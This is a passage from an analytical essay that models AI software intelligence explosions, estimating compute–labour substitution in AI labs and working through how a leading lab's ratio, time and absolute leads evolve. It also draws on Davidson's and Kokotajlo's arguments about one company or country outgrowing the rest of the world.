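| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | none | 1.25 |

A sixfold increase in research input makes progress six times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 2.8 times as fast if λ is 0.6. Giving compute a weight of two thirds also lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8. Progress would slow from its top speed once research input stopped rising.

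If compute and labour are complements, the loop can therefore accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed staff of humans could then produce an explosion without any automation. If compute and labour are substitutes, labour's weight approaches one as labour grows, so the condition is again *r* > 1.

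The ceiling may matter less than it seems if a lab can make a lot of progress before reaching it. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that cognitive labour probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. He concludes that there is a good chance that compute would not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages. The main estimate he discusses comes from manufacturing plants, where a machine has a fixed job and a worker cannot redesign it, whereas AI researchers can change their experiments.

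A reader argued to Davidson that the labs' ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them would have become a hard bottleneck by now. Under the CES formula, if a lab starts with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, and its compute per researcher then rises 1,000-fold, a sensible lab would cut compute's share of its budget from a half to about 6 per cent, because more chips would add so little. Labs in fact spend more on research compute than on salaries. Davidson found the argument compelling and said that anyone using this simple formula should set ρ above −0.2, which with equal weights puts the ceiling at more than 32 times.

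He thought the argument had less force if the scarce input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than compute itself. Labs have far more chips than they did ten years ago, but their largest training runs have grown too, so the number of such experiments may have changed little.

### Evidence from how labs spend their money

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, labs use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more. If the relative price of compute halves and σ is 2.58, compute per researcher rises sixfold, so spending on compute triples relative to spending on staff. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher rises only 1.4-fold, and spending shifts towards staff.

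Writing *H* for the number of staff, *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of a unit of compute, the choice of a lab that minimises its costs satisfies

$$\ln\frac{X}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\sigma\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

so σ is the slope of a straight line through the data. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for this raw-compute version is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for the guesswork in the data. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes.

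They also tested a version in which the input is the number of frontier-scale experiments. This number is the ratio of research compute to *T*, the compute that the lab uses for training its models, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The price of one such experiment is proportional to *pT*, which adds a term to the equation:

$$\ln\frac{X}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+(1-\sigma)\ln T$$

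The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the data problems included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Over the same period, labs moved their spending from wages towards compute. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, this shift means that labs were replacing people with compute. If it is the price of a frontier-scale experiment, the shift means that labs kept paying for experiments because they could not do without them.

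#### Problems with the data

Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same every year. They warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs 10 per cent.

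The method also underestimates total research compute. A commenter calculated that it values OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $30 million, when the company actually spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that such an error does not affect the estimate of σ if it is unrelated to the relative price of compute. That condition is doubtful because compute became cheaper in the same years that labs probably expanded their experiments.

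Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in every check, but the raw-compute result also changes more than this suggests. Most checks do support their description. σ is 2.30 using only DeepMind, whose wage data are best, and 2.77 using a method that allows for labs' own effect on wages. But using only data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out complements. When they adjust the price of compute, σ falls to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but only one standard error from it. The frontier estimate stays close to zero in most of the checks.

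The published paper does not favour either version. When Whitfill and Wu first posted the work online, they leaned towards the frontier version, because adding training compute to a correct raw-compute equation should not change σ. They conceded that this reasoning could be wrong, since adding a control variable can make a wrong model worse. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, now call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether a lab needs more experimental compute as its training runs grow. The estimates are good evidence that the result depends on this question, but they only weakly support either version.

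### If software makes experiments cheaper

The adjustment that lowered σ to 0.89 came from an argument in the online discussion that when software halves the compute needed to train a model, it also halves the compute needed for many experiments. Forethought makes the related point that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If so, each doubling of efficiency gives a lab twice the labour and twice the experiments. Research input then doubles whatever the value of ρ, so the condition for acceleration is again *r* > 1, and there is no ceiling even if labour and compute are strong complements.

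The condition changes, but so does the estimate of *r*. If better software makes experiments cheaper in the future, it also did so in the past, so OpenAI's supply of experiments grew faster than its chips. Adding the growth rate of software (1.1) to the growth rate of compute (1.3) gives

$$g_E=0.67\times(1.3+1.1)+0.33\times0.85\approx1.89$$

and *r* drops from 0.96 to about 0.58. With tenfold software progress it drops from 2.0 to about 0.85. Both values are still below one. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the two corrections are in fact the same test, since the adjusted *r* is above one exactly when (1 − *s*) times the original *r* is above one. The historical record already contains whatever help labs got from cheaper experiments, so a forecaster cannot add that help a second time. What the argument does achieve is to remove the ceiling from the case of strong complements.

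It also assumes that the compute needed for experiments, which mostly involve training models, falls at the same rate as the compute needed to run AI researchers. Whitfill worked out the conditions for separate rates. If the inputs are complements, the slower improvement limits overall progress, so returns have to be above one for both kinds of efficiency. Experiments may become more like running models as labs use more of their chips to generate training data, which would bring the two rates closer.

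#### Experiments that grow with the frontier

The argument fails in the frontier version. If software doubles in efficiency, the same chips run twice as many experiments of a fixed size. But the lab can also use the new software to train a better model with the same chips, and an experiment at that model's scale still takes as many chips as before. The gain doubles both the top and the bottom of the ratio *X*/*T*, so it cancels out.

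A lab could avoid this by freezing the frontier, which means it stops making its largest models better and trains models of the same capability with less and less compute. The number of experiments at that level would then grow with efficiency, at least for a while. But the lab would give up smarter AI researchers in the meantime, and by Davidson and Houlden's estimates the loop can't accelerate without them.

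AI researchers might instead become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. If a lab can learn what it needs from a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can do 1,000 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as constant, and a constant multiplier changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. If AI systems steadily raised the multiplier, labour would be replacing compute.

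There is some evidence that small experiments miss the most important algorithmic improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that need the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar view, and think some methods might even reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale, so a lab testing only small models would discard them. Both findings come from studying methods that people invented, usually with growing budgets, so they do not show how far a better experimenter could extrapolate from small experiments.

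### Algorithms that need more chips to pay off

So far, scarce compute has slowed the discovery of better software. It may also limit the value of software that a lab has already discovered. The usual model sets capability equal to effective compute, *A* × *T*, so doubling *A* is always worth as much as doubling *T*. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the scale-dependent gains in the Transformer experiments make this model wrong, and offer an extreme alternative:

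$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

The formula multiplies the amount of compute, *T*, by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. Suppose *T* is 100 in arbitrary units. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 200 adds nothing, because the lab lacks the chips to use the better algorithms. If *T* also rises to 200, capability reaches 40,000.

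A lab with fixed compute cannot raise capability above $T^{2}$. Once *A* reaches *T*, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency drops from one to zero, and the feedback loop stops however high *r* is. AI researchers could still develop better methods, but the lab would benefit from them only after buying more chips.

The real relationship is probably less abrupt. Ho and colleagues modeled capability as $C=k\ln F+b$ and assumed that better software raises *b*, which adds the same amount of capability at every level of training compute. Software could instead raise *k*, the gain in capability from more compute, which would make an improvement worth more to a lab with a larger training budget. They left this possibility for later work because testing it requires frontier models trained at very different scales.

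If a lab with fixed compute can count only on gains that do not depend on scale, its *r* could be very low. Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains at only about 9 per cent a year between 2012 and 2023. Dividing that by OpenAI's growth in research input would give an *r* below 0.1. This is a very low floor, because the study leaves out most gains from data and all gains from post-training, and because it covers a different period from OpenAI's hiring data. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem with a much milder factor of 0.56.

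Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why even a mild correction could be too large. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. A lab with growing budgets has little reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs. If chips had been permanently scarce, researchers would have had the opposite incentive, and they could not even have tested the methods that dominate today. Economists call it directed technical change when incentives shape what people invent. An AI system trying to improve itself on fixed chips might therefore look for small-scale methods and find them, as academic labs already do to some extent.

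The counterargument makes the past weaker evidence both for and against gains from small-scale experiments. It explains why the record contains few such gains, but it does not show that large ones exist. Academic researchers have worked with small budgets for years and have had good reasons to look for methods that need little compute, though they have much less labour than an automated lab would have.

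### Experiments on compute and labour

More analysis of lab budgets is unlikely to settle this, since the result depends on data that labs keep private and on an assumption about the size of experiments. Epoch AI proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. It also proposes testing more systematically whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Few organisations could run the second test at frontier scale, because it takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

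Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, and want to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. Such trials would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead of human labour. A lab could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be even cheaper.

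In principle, the managers' three answers provide a test of ρ. If Cobb-Douglas is right, the speed-ups from doubling each input separately multiply to give the speed-up from doubling both. If the inputs are complements, the product is smaller than that. But a doubling is too small a change to show the difference. With equal weights, a λ of 1 and a ρ of −0.4, doubling either input alone makes progress 1.38 times as fast. The product is 1.91, compared with 2 for doubling both, a gap of about 5 per cent, and no manager's guess is that accurate. With tenfold increases, the product would be 6 and the speed-up from increasing both inputs would be 10, a difference that a survey might detect.

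Trials with AI labour could reach changes of that size, because a lab can run ten times as many AI agents for a month but cannot hire ten times as many people. The agents need chips too, so the lab would have to keep the compute that runs them separate from the compute for their experiments. It would also have to vary the size of the models under study, since the two versions of the CES formula differ on whether larger frontier models make experiments scarcer. A month would probably be too short to capture directed technical change, because teams with few chips would mostly use the methods they already had, while a lab that expected years of fixed compute might develop new ones.

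## From the parameter to the gap between two labs

Every estimate and correction so far describes a single lab. To see whether the leader of two labs pulls away, one can assume both follow the same law of idea production and compare their progress over time. The two-lab results below are derived from this law, not taken from a published study, so they can be no more reliable than the law itself.

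Suppose that AI systems do all the research at both labs, that neither lab learns anything from the other, and that λ, β and θ are the same for both. Each lab also has the same fixed stock of compute, *c*, and uses it only to run AI researchers. With *L* for the leader and *F* for the follower, the closed loop gives each lab's growth rate:

$$g_L=\theta c^{\lambda}A_L^{\lambda-\beta},\qquad g_F=\theta c^{\lambda}A_F^{\lambda-\beta}$$

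Dividing one by the other removes θ and *c*:

$$\frac{g_L}{g_F}=\left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The fraction in brackets is the ratio lead, the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's, and it starts above one. If *r* is above one, λ − β is positive, so the leader's efficiency grows faster than the follower's and the ratio rises. If *r* is one, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If *r* is below one, the follower's efficiency grows faster and the ratio falls towards one, which is parity.

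Solving the law also shows how fast this happens. With *q* as shorthand for λ − β, each lab follows

$$A(t)^{-q}=A(0)^{-q}-q\,\theta c^{\lambda}t$$

unless *q* is zero, in which case its efficiency grows exponentially.

### A leader one doubling ahead

In this example, the follower starts with an efficiency of 1 and the leader with 2. λ is 0.5, and the follower's initial growth rate is 1 a year, a pace at which its efficiency would double in about eight months. An eight-month lead is plausible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

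The table shows both labs over six years at three values of *r*, with β equal to 0.36, 0.5 and 0.71 respectively.

| *r* | | Start | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Follower | 1 | 10.5 | 377 | 824,000 |
| 1.4 | Leader | 2 | 28.4 | 2,140 | 1.6 billion |
| 1.4 | **Ratio** | 2 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1,900 |
| 1 | Follower | 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 403 |
| 1 | Leader | 2 | 14.8 | 109 | 807 |
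| 1 | **Ratio** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Follower | 1 | 5.3 | 18 | 47 |
| 0.7 | Leader | 2 | 8.7 | 26 | 65 |
| 0.7 | **Ratio** | 2 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 1.37 |

The ratio of 1,900 depends heavily on the date. At *r* = 1.4 the leader's curve approaches a vertical asymptote at 6.3 years, so it is very steep by year six. A year earlier the ratio is only 16. The ratio also depends on λ, and would be about 3.4 after six years if λ were 0.25 and *r* still 1.4.

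At *r* = 0.7, the two labs approach parity slowly. After six years, the follower's efficiency has risen 47-fold, but the leader's software is still 37 per cent more efficient than the follower's. A lab can therefore keep a useful part of its ratio lead for years, even if it loses that lead in the long run.

### Why the time lead does not change

The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. In the example it is about 0.66 years at *r* = 1.4, 0.69 years at *r* = 1 and 0.75 years at *r* = 0.7. Within each case it is the same on every date. Setting the follower's efficiency at time *t* + τ equal to the leader's at time *t* gives

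$$\tau=\frac{A_F(0)^{-q}-A_L(0)^{-q}}{q\,\theta c^{\lambda}}$$

and *t* does not appear on the right-hand side.

Under this law, a lab's growth rate depends only on its efficiency and compute, so when the follower reaches an efficiency of 2, it grows as fast as the leader did at 2. It then follows the leader's path with a constant delay. At *r* = 1.4, the follower's efficiency curve becomes vertical after 7 years, 0.66 years after the leader's.

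Gan derives a similar result, the replay identity, for one lab that delays its research. If the lab has as much research compute at each stage as it would have had without the delay, it reaches every milestone later by exactly the length of the delay. Gan's research equation lets productivity vary with capability in almost any way, so a constant time lead does not depend on the form of the Jones law. The lead would also stay constant if scarce compute capped research input, as long as both labs had the same cap.

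The constant time lead also explains why the ratio changes. The leader's present efficiency, divided by the follower's, is the factor by which the leader has grown during the last τ years:

$$\ln\frac{A_L}{A_F}=\tau\times\text{(the leader's average growth rate over the last }\tau\text{ years)}$$

If growth speeds up, the same eight months contain more doublings, so the ratio rises. At *r* = 1.4, by the end of year six, the follower's efficiency doubles about every five weeks and the leader's about every 12 days.

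#### A large ratio lead without an *r* above one

Anything that speeds up progress increases the ratio lead, including the one-time jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that this jump makes progress eight times as fast.

Suppose that software efficiency triples every year before either lab automates its research, and that the leader is eight months ahead. The leader's software is then about 2.1 times as efficient as the follower's. When the leader automates its research, it starts to progress eight times as fast, while the follower needs another eight months to automate its own. In those eight months the leader makes more than five years of progress at the old pace. When the follower automates, the leader is still eight months ahead, but its software is now about 350 times as efficient as the follower's.

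This calculation assumes that both labs have equal compute, that automation arrives all at once at a given level of efficiency, and that *r* is close enough to one for the higher speed to last eight months. If AI takes over the work gradually, the ratio grows more gradually. An *r* below one would later reduce the ratio, but only after it had become very large. In the months that matter most to a rival, the size of the jump may therefore matter more than whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.1.

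### Which lead compounds

The absolute gap, the leader's efficiency minus the follower's, is a third way to measure the lead. At *r* = 0.7 it grows from 1 to about 18 in six years, although the ratio falls from 2 to 1.37 and the time lead stays at 0.75 years. Because the time lead is constant, the absolute gap widens whenever a lab adds more efficiency each year than the year before, which happens if β is below 1 + λ. With steeper diminishing returns, such as the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy with λ set to 1, the absolute gap would close too.

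Whether a lead compounds therefore depends on the measure. At *r* = 0.7, the same lead grows in absolute terms, shrinks as a ratio and stays constant when measured in months.

| Measure | *r* above one | *r* equal to one | *r* below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio lead | Grows | Constant | Shrinks towards one |
| Time lead | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Absolute gap | Grows | Grows | Grows if β is below 1 + λ |

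The ratio and the absolute gap also depend on the scale used to measure AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio becomes a difference. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the leader in the example starts 4.5 points ahead. After six years its lead is about 49 points at *r* = 1.4, still 4.5 points at *r* = 1, and about 2 points at *r* = 0.7.

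The time lead compares the dates on which two labs reach the same point, so it is the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. This makes it the easiest lead to measure and the hardest to misread. But the value of an eight-month lead depends on how much changes in eight months, which the time lead does not measure.

#### An argument that confused the measures

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning the power to take over the world, even if AI progress sped up gradually. He later withdrew part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, after finding that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time.

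Kokotajlo's model has several projects, each of which discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has, which is the case of *r* = 1. If all projects keep their ideas secret, the leader's surplus of ideas grows, but its time lead stays fixed. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they remain three seconds apart. If the projects share ideas, the time lead shrinks, as the next section discusses.

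The lead needed for a decisive advantage may also shrink. Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year lead in technology was enough during and after the industrial revolution. He reasons that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. By this reasoning, a constant eight-month lead becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up, because it equals more years of progress at the old pace.

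A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He replied that it might, and that a better model would probably start from the lead in ideas. His evidence about the 30 years is a judgement about history, so it cannot settle which measure matters. That probably depends on what the lead is used for. A company selling AI systems would gain from doing the same work at a 1,900th of its rival's cost, while a government that wants to test its defences before a rival has the same weapon would care about how many months it has.

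### When one lab has more compute

Labs rarely have equal numbers of chips. If each lab has its own stock of compute, the ratio of their growth rates becomes

$$\frac{g_L}{g_F}=\left(\frac{c_L}{c_F}\right)^{\lambda}\left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{\lambda-\beta}$$

A difference in θ would work in the same way. If λ is 0.5, a lab whose better-organised research makes θ twice as high has the same advantage as a lab with four times the compute.

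#### Returns below one

When *r* is below one, each lab's path eventually depends on its compute and not on its starting point. The term $A(0)^{-q}$ is a constant, while the term that contains compute grows with time. The ratio lead settles at

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F}\;\to\;\left(\frac{c_L}{c_F}\right)^{r/(1-r)}$$

At *r* = 0.7 the exponent is 2.33, so a lab with twice its rival's compute eventually has software about five times as efficient, whatever the starting lead. If the leader has the extra compute and its software starts out twice as efficient, its lead grows to 3.4 times in six years. If its software starts out 10 times as efficient, its lead shrinks to 6.9 times over the same period.

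A leader can therefore hold a permanent ratio lead even with an *r* well below one, as long as it keeps more compute than its rival. If the follower has the extra chips instead, it overtakes the leader and ends up five times ahead.

#### Returns of exactly one

At *r* = 1, a lab's software level has no effect on its growth rate, so the lab with more compute always grows faster. With λ at 0.5, a lab with twice the compute grows 41 per cent faster. If the leader has this advantage, its ratio lead rises from 2 to 24 in six years and keeps rising without limit. If the follower has it, the follower catches up and then pulls ahead, also without limit.

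#### Returns above one

Above one, the head start matters permanently, and the result depends on which lab reaches its vertical line earlier. Setting the two dates equal gives the compute that the follower needs to win:

$$\frac{c_F}{c_L}>\left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{1-1/r}$$

This is also the condition for the follower to grow faster than the leader at the start. When *r* is above one, the lab that is growing faster goes on to win, even if it is behind.

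At *r* = 1.4, a follower one doubling behind needs only about 22 per cent more compute than the leader, and a follower ten times behind needs about 93 per cent more. The table gives the conditions for other values.

| *r* | Long-run lead of a lab with twice the compute | Compute that a follower needs, 2 times behind | Compute that a follower needs, 10 times behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | More than the leader | More than the leader |
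| 0.7 | 5 times | More than the leader | More than the leader |
| 0.9 | About 500 times | More than the leader | More than the leader |
| 1 | No limit | More than the leader | More than the leader |
| 1.4 | No limit, if it gets ahead | 1.22 times the leader's | 1.93 times the leader's |
| 2 | No limit, if it gets ahead | 1.41 times the leader's | 3.16 times the leader's |

Even with accelerating returns, a small software lead gives a lab little protection against a rival with more chips. At *r* = 1.4, doubling software efficiency is worth about as much as having a fifth more compute.

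#### How long overtaking takes

Which lab would win in the long run may not matter much if the long run never comes. If the follower again starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 1 a year, and the leader has half as much compute, the follower overtakes after about 2.3 years at *r* = 1.4, 2.4 years at *r* = 1 and 2.6 years at *r* = 0.7. So *r* hardly affects when the follower overtakes, but it strongly affects how far ahead the follower gets afterwards.

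A follower whose compute advantage is only slightly above the threshold in the table can take years to overtake the leader. At *r* = 1.4, where the threshold is 22 per cent, a follower with 25 per cent more compute overtakes only after 6.3 years, when both labs' software is about six million times as efficient as the follower's was at the start. If software reached its limits before then, the leader would still be ahead when the race ended.

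#### If experiments also need compute

So far compute has only run AI researchers. If labs also need it for experiments, extra chips help a lab twice, because they run more researchers and more experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula from the previous section, with *s* as compute's weight, the ratio lead then grows at equal compute only if (1 − *s*)*r* is above one. Below that threshold, it settles at

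$$\left(\frac{c_L}{c_F}\right)^{r/(1-(1-s)r)}$$

With OpenAI's figures, an *r* of 0.96 and a compute weight of two thirds, a lab with twice the compute would eventually have software about 2.7 times as efficient. With tenfold software progress and an *r* of 2.0, its software would be about 60 times as efficient. The result is as sensitive to the disputed rate of software progress as *r* is.

At Davidson and Houlden's central values, a lab is only slightly above the threshold, and a follower one doubling behind would need just 6 per cent more compute to win. Their median estimate therefore implies self-sustaining acceleration but almost no lasting protection for the leader's software advantage.

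#### If both labs keep buying chips

The time lead stays constant only if both labs have the same compute at each stage of progress, rather than on each date. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can match the earlier lab's pace while using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of one half. If it uses the full half, it moves through each stage faster than the earlier lab did.

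Suppose both labs in the example have the same compute on every date and that it quadruples each year. At *r* = 1 the ratio lead stays at 2, because both labs speed up equally. The time lead falls from about seven months to under four months after one year and two months after two years. Growth in compute from outside the loop therefore shrinks the leader's time lead, even if the rival never has more chips.

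### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to national economies, though he calls his conclusions tentative. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, so the American economy would stay about eight times as large as the British one. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger country grows faster and eventually produces more than 99 per cent of world output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

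His result agrees with the two-lab derivation because a country's share of output is a ratio measure. In his equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the smaller country follows the larger one's curve some years later. The leader's share approaches 100 per cent while its lead in years stays constant.

The ratio formula also shows how fast a lab must grow to reach a given share of two labs' combined efficiency. A lab with 99 per cent is 99 times as efficient as its rival, a gap of 6.6 doublings. With an eight-month lead, its efficiency has to double about every five weeks. For countries, whose leads may last much longer, Davidson's condition is that output doubles every couple of years.

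#### Trade and pooled compute

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If every country gained the new technology at the same time and the others formed a trading bloc, that bloc would have 75 per cent and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

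The 50 per cent rule corresponds to an extreme case of the compute condition. The closed loop gives Davidson's curve when λ is one and β is zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. A lab's growth rate is then proportional to *c* × *A*, so doubling its software helps as much as doubling its compute, and the lab with the larger product wins. Where ideas do get harder to find, compute counts for more than software, and a lab with most of the combined research labour can still lose.

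If four labs have equal compute and the three that are behind merge, the merged lab has three times the leader's compute. At *r* = 1.4, it would eventually overtake the leader even if its software were 47 times less efficient. If its software were ten times less efficient and its efficiency initially grew at a rate of 1 a year, it would overtake the leader after about 4.6 years. Rival companies may find a merger hard to arrange, and competition law might prevent it, but governments could bring one about.

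Davidson worries more about another objection, that countries behind the leader can copy its technology. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

#### Turning a software lead into more chips

In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first gain a temporary lead by automating AI research before its rivals. It might then secure the lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, which it could afford because its better products attract more investment or its better software lets it earn more from each chip. He also mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals.

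Buying chips would change the two-lab result, because compute would no longer be independent of software. Suppose that whenever the leader's ratio lead doubles, its compute advantage doubles η times. Its growth rate relative to the follower's is then the ratio lead raised to the power λ(1 + η) − β, so the ratio lead grows if

$$r\,(1+\eta)>1$$

At *r* = 0.7 this needs an η of about 0.43, meaning each doubling of the software lead brings about 35 per cent more compute relative to the rival. With OpenAI's *r* of 0.96 and a compute weight of two thirds, each doubling would have to bring about 63 per cent more. A company's lead, measured as a ratio, could therefore grow even though its software loop would slow down on fixed compute.

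Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop within a single company. Better models raise revenue, which pays for more chips, and they say this is already happening. They also report that outside investment pays for much of the labs' spending. A lab's compute may therefore depend more on investors' expectations than on its current software lead, and investors can fund a follower too. Nobody has published an estimate of η, so the size of this effect is unknown.

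Davidson's company would also need more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than the rest of the world combined. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. Davidson originally doubted this would happen, because he expected capital to double about once a year just after AI matched human abilities. He later found it more plausible, since the company would be using the much stronger AI available after a software intelligence explosion.

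The nine months in this calculation are a time lead. In the two-lab model, an *r* above one lets the company's AI systems improve much further before the rival reaches the same point, but it does not lengthen the lead.

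## What changes the result for real labs

When two labs follow the same law with equal compute, the time lead stays constant and the ratio lead grows only if *r* is above one. This result depends on assumptions that all fail for real labs. It assumes that software can improve without limit, that AI can improve all of it, and that each lab uses every improvement immediately. It also assumes that a lab's chip supply does not depend on its sales, and that neither lab copies the other or chooses to slow down.

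### Limits on software

Gains from software must end somewhere, because no software will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. In their Forethought model, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI system that can do all AI research. They assume that training such a system takes about 10²⁸ FLOP and a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, and they allow two to six orders of magnitude for the gap. They guess that software could then gain a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude by learning more efficiently than people do, because people see little data, much of it irrelevant, and the brain has physical constraints that software lacks. They acknowledge one reason for doubt, which is that Epoch AI has found no gain in training efficiency much larger than a hundredfold, and that gain took three years.

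In the model, *r* falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. It starts at 1.2, their median, which already includes a deduction for fixed compute. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, or about 36 doublings, *r* falls to one after six doublings, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table applies this rule to a leader eight months ahead. As in the previous section, software efficiency triples every year before a lab automates its research and improves eight times as fast just afterwards. Each figure is the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's.

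| Months after the leader automates | Limit 6 orders of magnitude away | Limit 11 orders away | Limit 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 (the follower automates) | 440 | 600 | 680 |
| 12 | 200 | 580 | 970 |
| 24 | 4 | 21 | 84 |
| 36 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The ratio lead grows to several hundred within a year and mostly disappears within three years. The time lead stays at eight months because the follower repeats the leader's path, but each lab completes fewer doublings in eight months as it approaches the limit. A more distant limit makes the ratio lead larger and longer-lasting, but still temporary.

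In the middle column, the leader's acceleration lasts about five months and shortens the doubling time by only 12 per cent. It ends before the follower has automated its research. Almost all of the peak therefore comes from the eightfold jump in speed.

The leader is more than 100 times ahead for about 13 months, and the long-run outcome depends on how it uses that time. It could sell services the follower cannot match, buy chips with the proceeds, or try to hold the follower back. If it does none of these, the follower reaches the same plateau eight months later.

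Davidson and Houlden also ran their model many times with values drawn from their ranges. In 57 per cent of runs, AI made at least three years of progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year. In 18 per cent, it made at least ten. At three years of progress per year, a rival eight months behind is behind by two years of progress at the old pace. They warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously, and say that the steady fall in *r* is a very specific assumption that could be too aggressive or too conservative.

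### Temporary growth spurts

A lab may run into a limit much sooner if AI can improve only part of its software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely and expect it to cause growth spurts. Take the earlier example, in which AI can improve only one of two training processes that each use half the compute. If the leader makes that process *z* times as efficient and the follower has not started, the ratio lead is

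$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2z}}$$

At *z* = 10 this is 1.8, and at *z* = 1,000 it is 2.0. However good its AI becomes, the leader cannot get more than a twofold advantage from the spurt. If AI could improve processes that use 90 per cent of the compute, the maximum would be tenfold.

The lead also shrinks quickly. Once the follower has made a tenfold improvement to the same process, a leader that has made a thousandfold improvement is only 1.1 times ahead overall. After a tenfold gain, the improved process uses 9 per cent of the remaining compute, so making it one per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.09 per cent. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, acceleration could continue in the long run only if β for that process were below −1, meaning that ideas got easier to find very quickly.

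A single process can also have a low limit on how far it can improve. If a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip, already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, it can improve at most twofold. Two labs that both reach this limit are level on that part of the software, whichever started first.

A lead from a spurt lasts only if the leader uses it to automate research on the remaining software before its rival does. Each newly automated part would then start another spurt, and the lead would widen and narrow several times.

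### The delay before an improvement helps research

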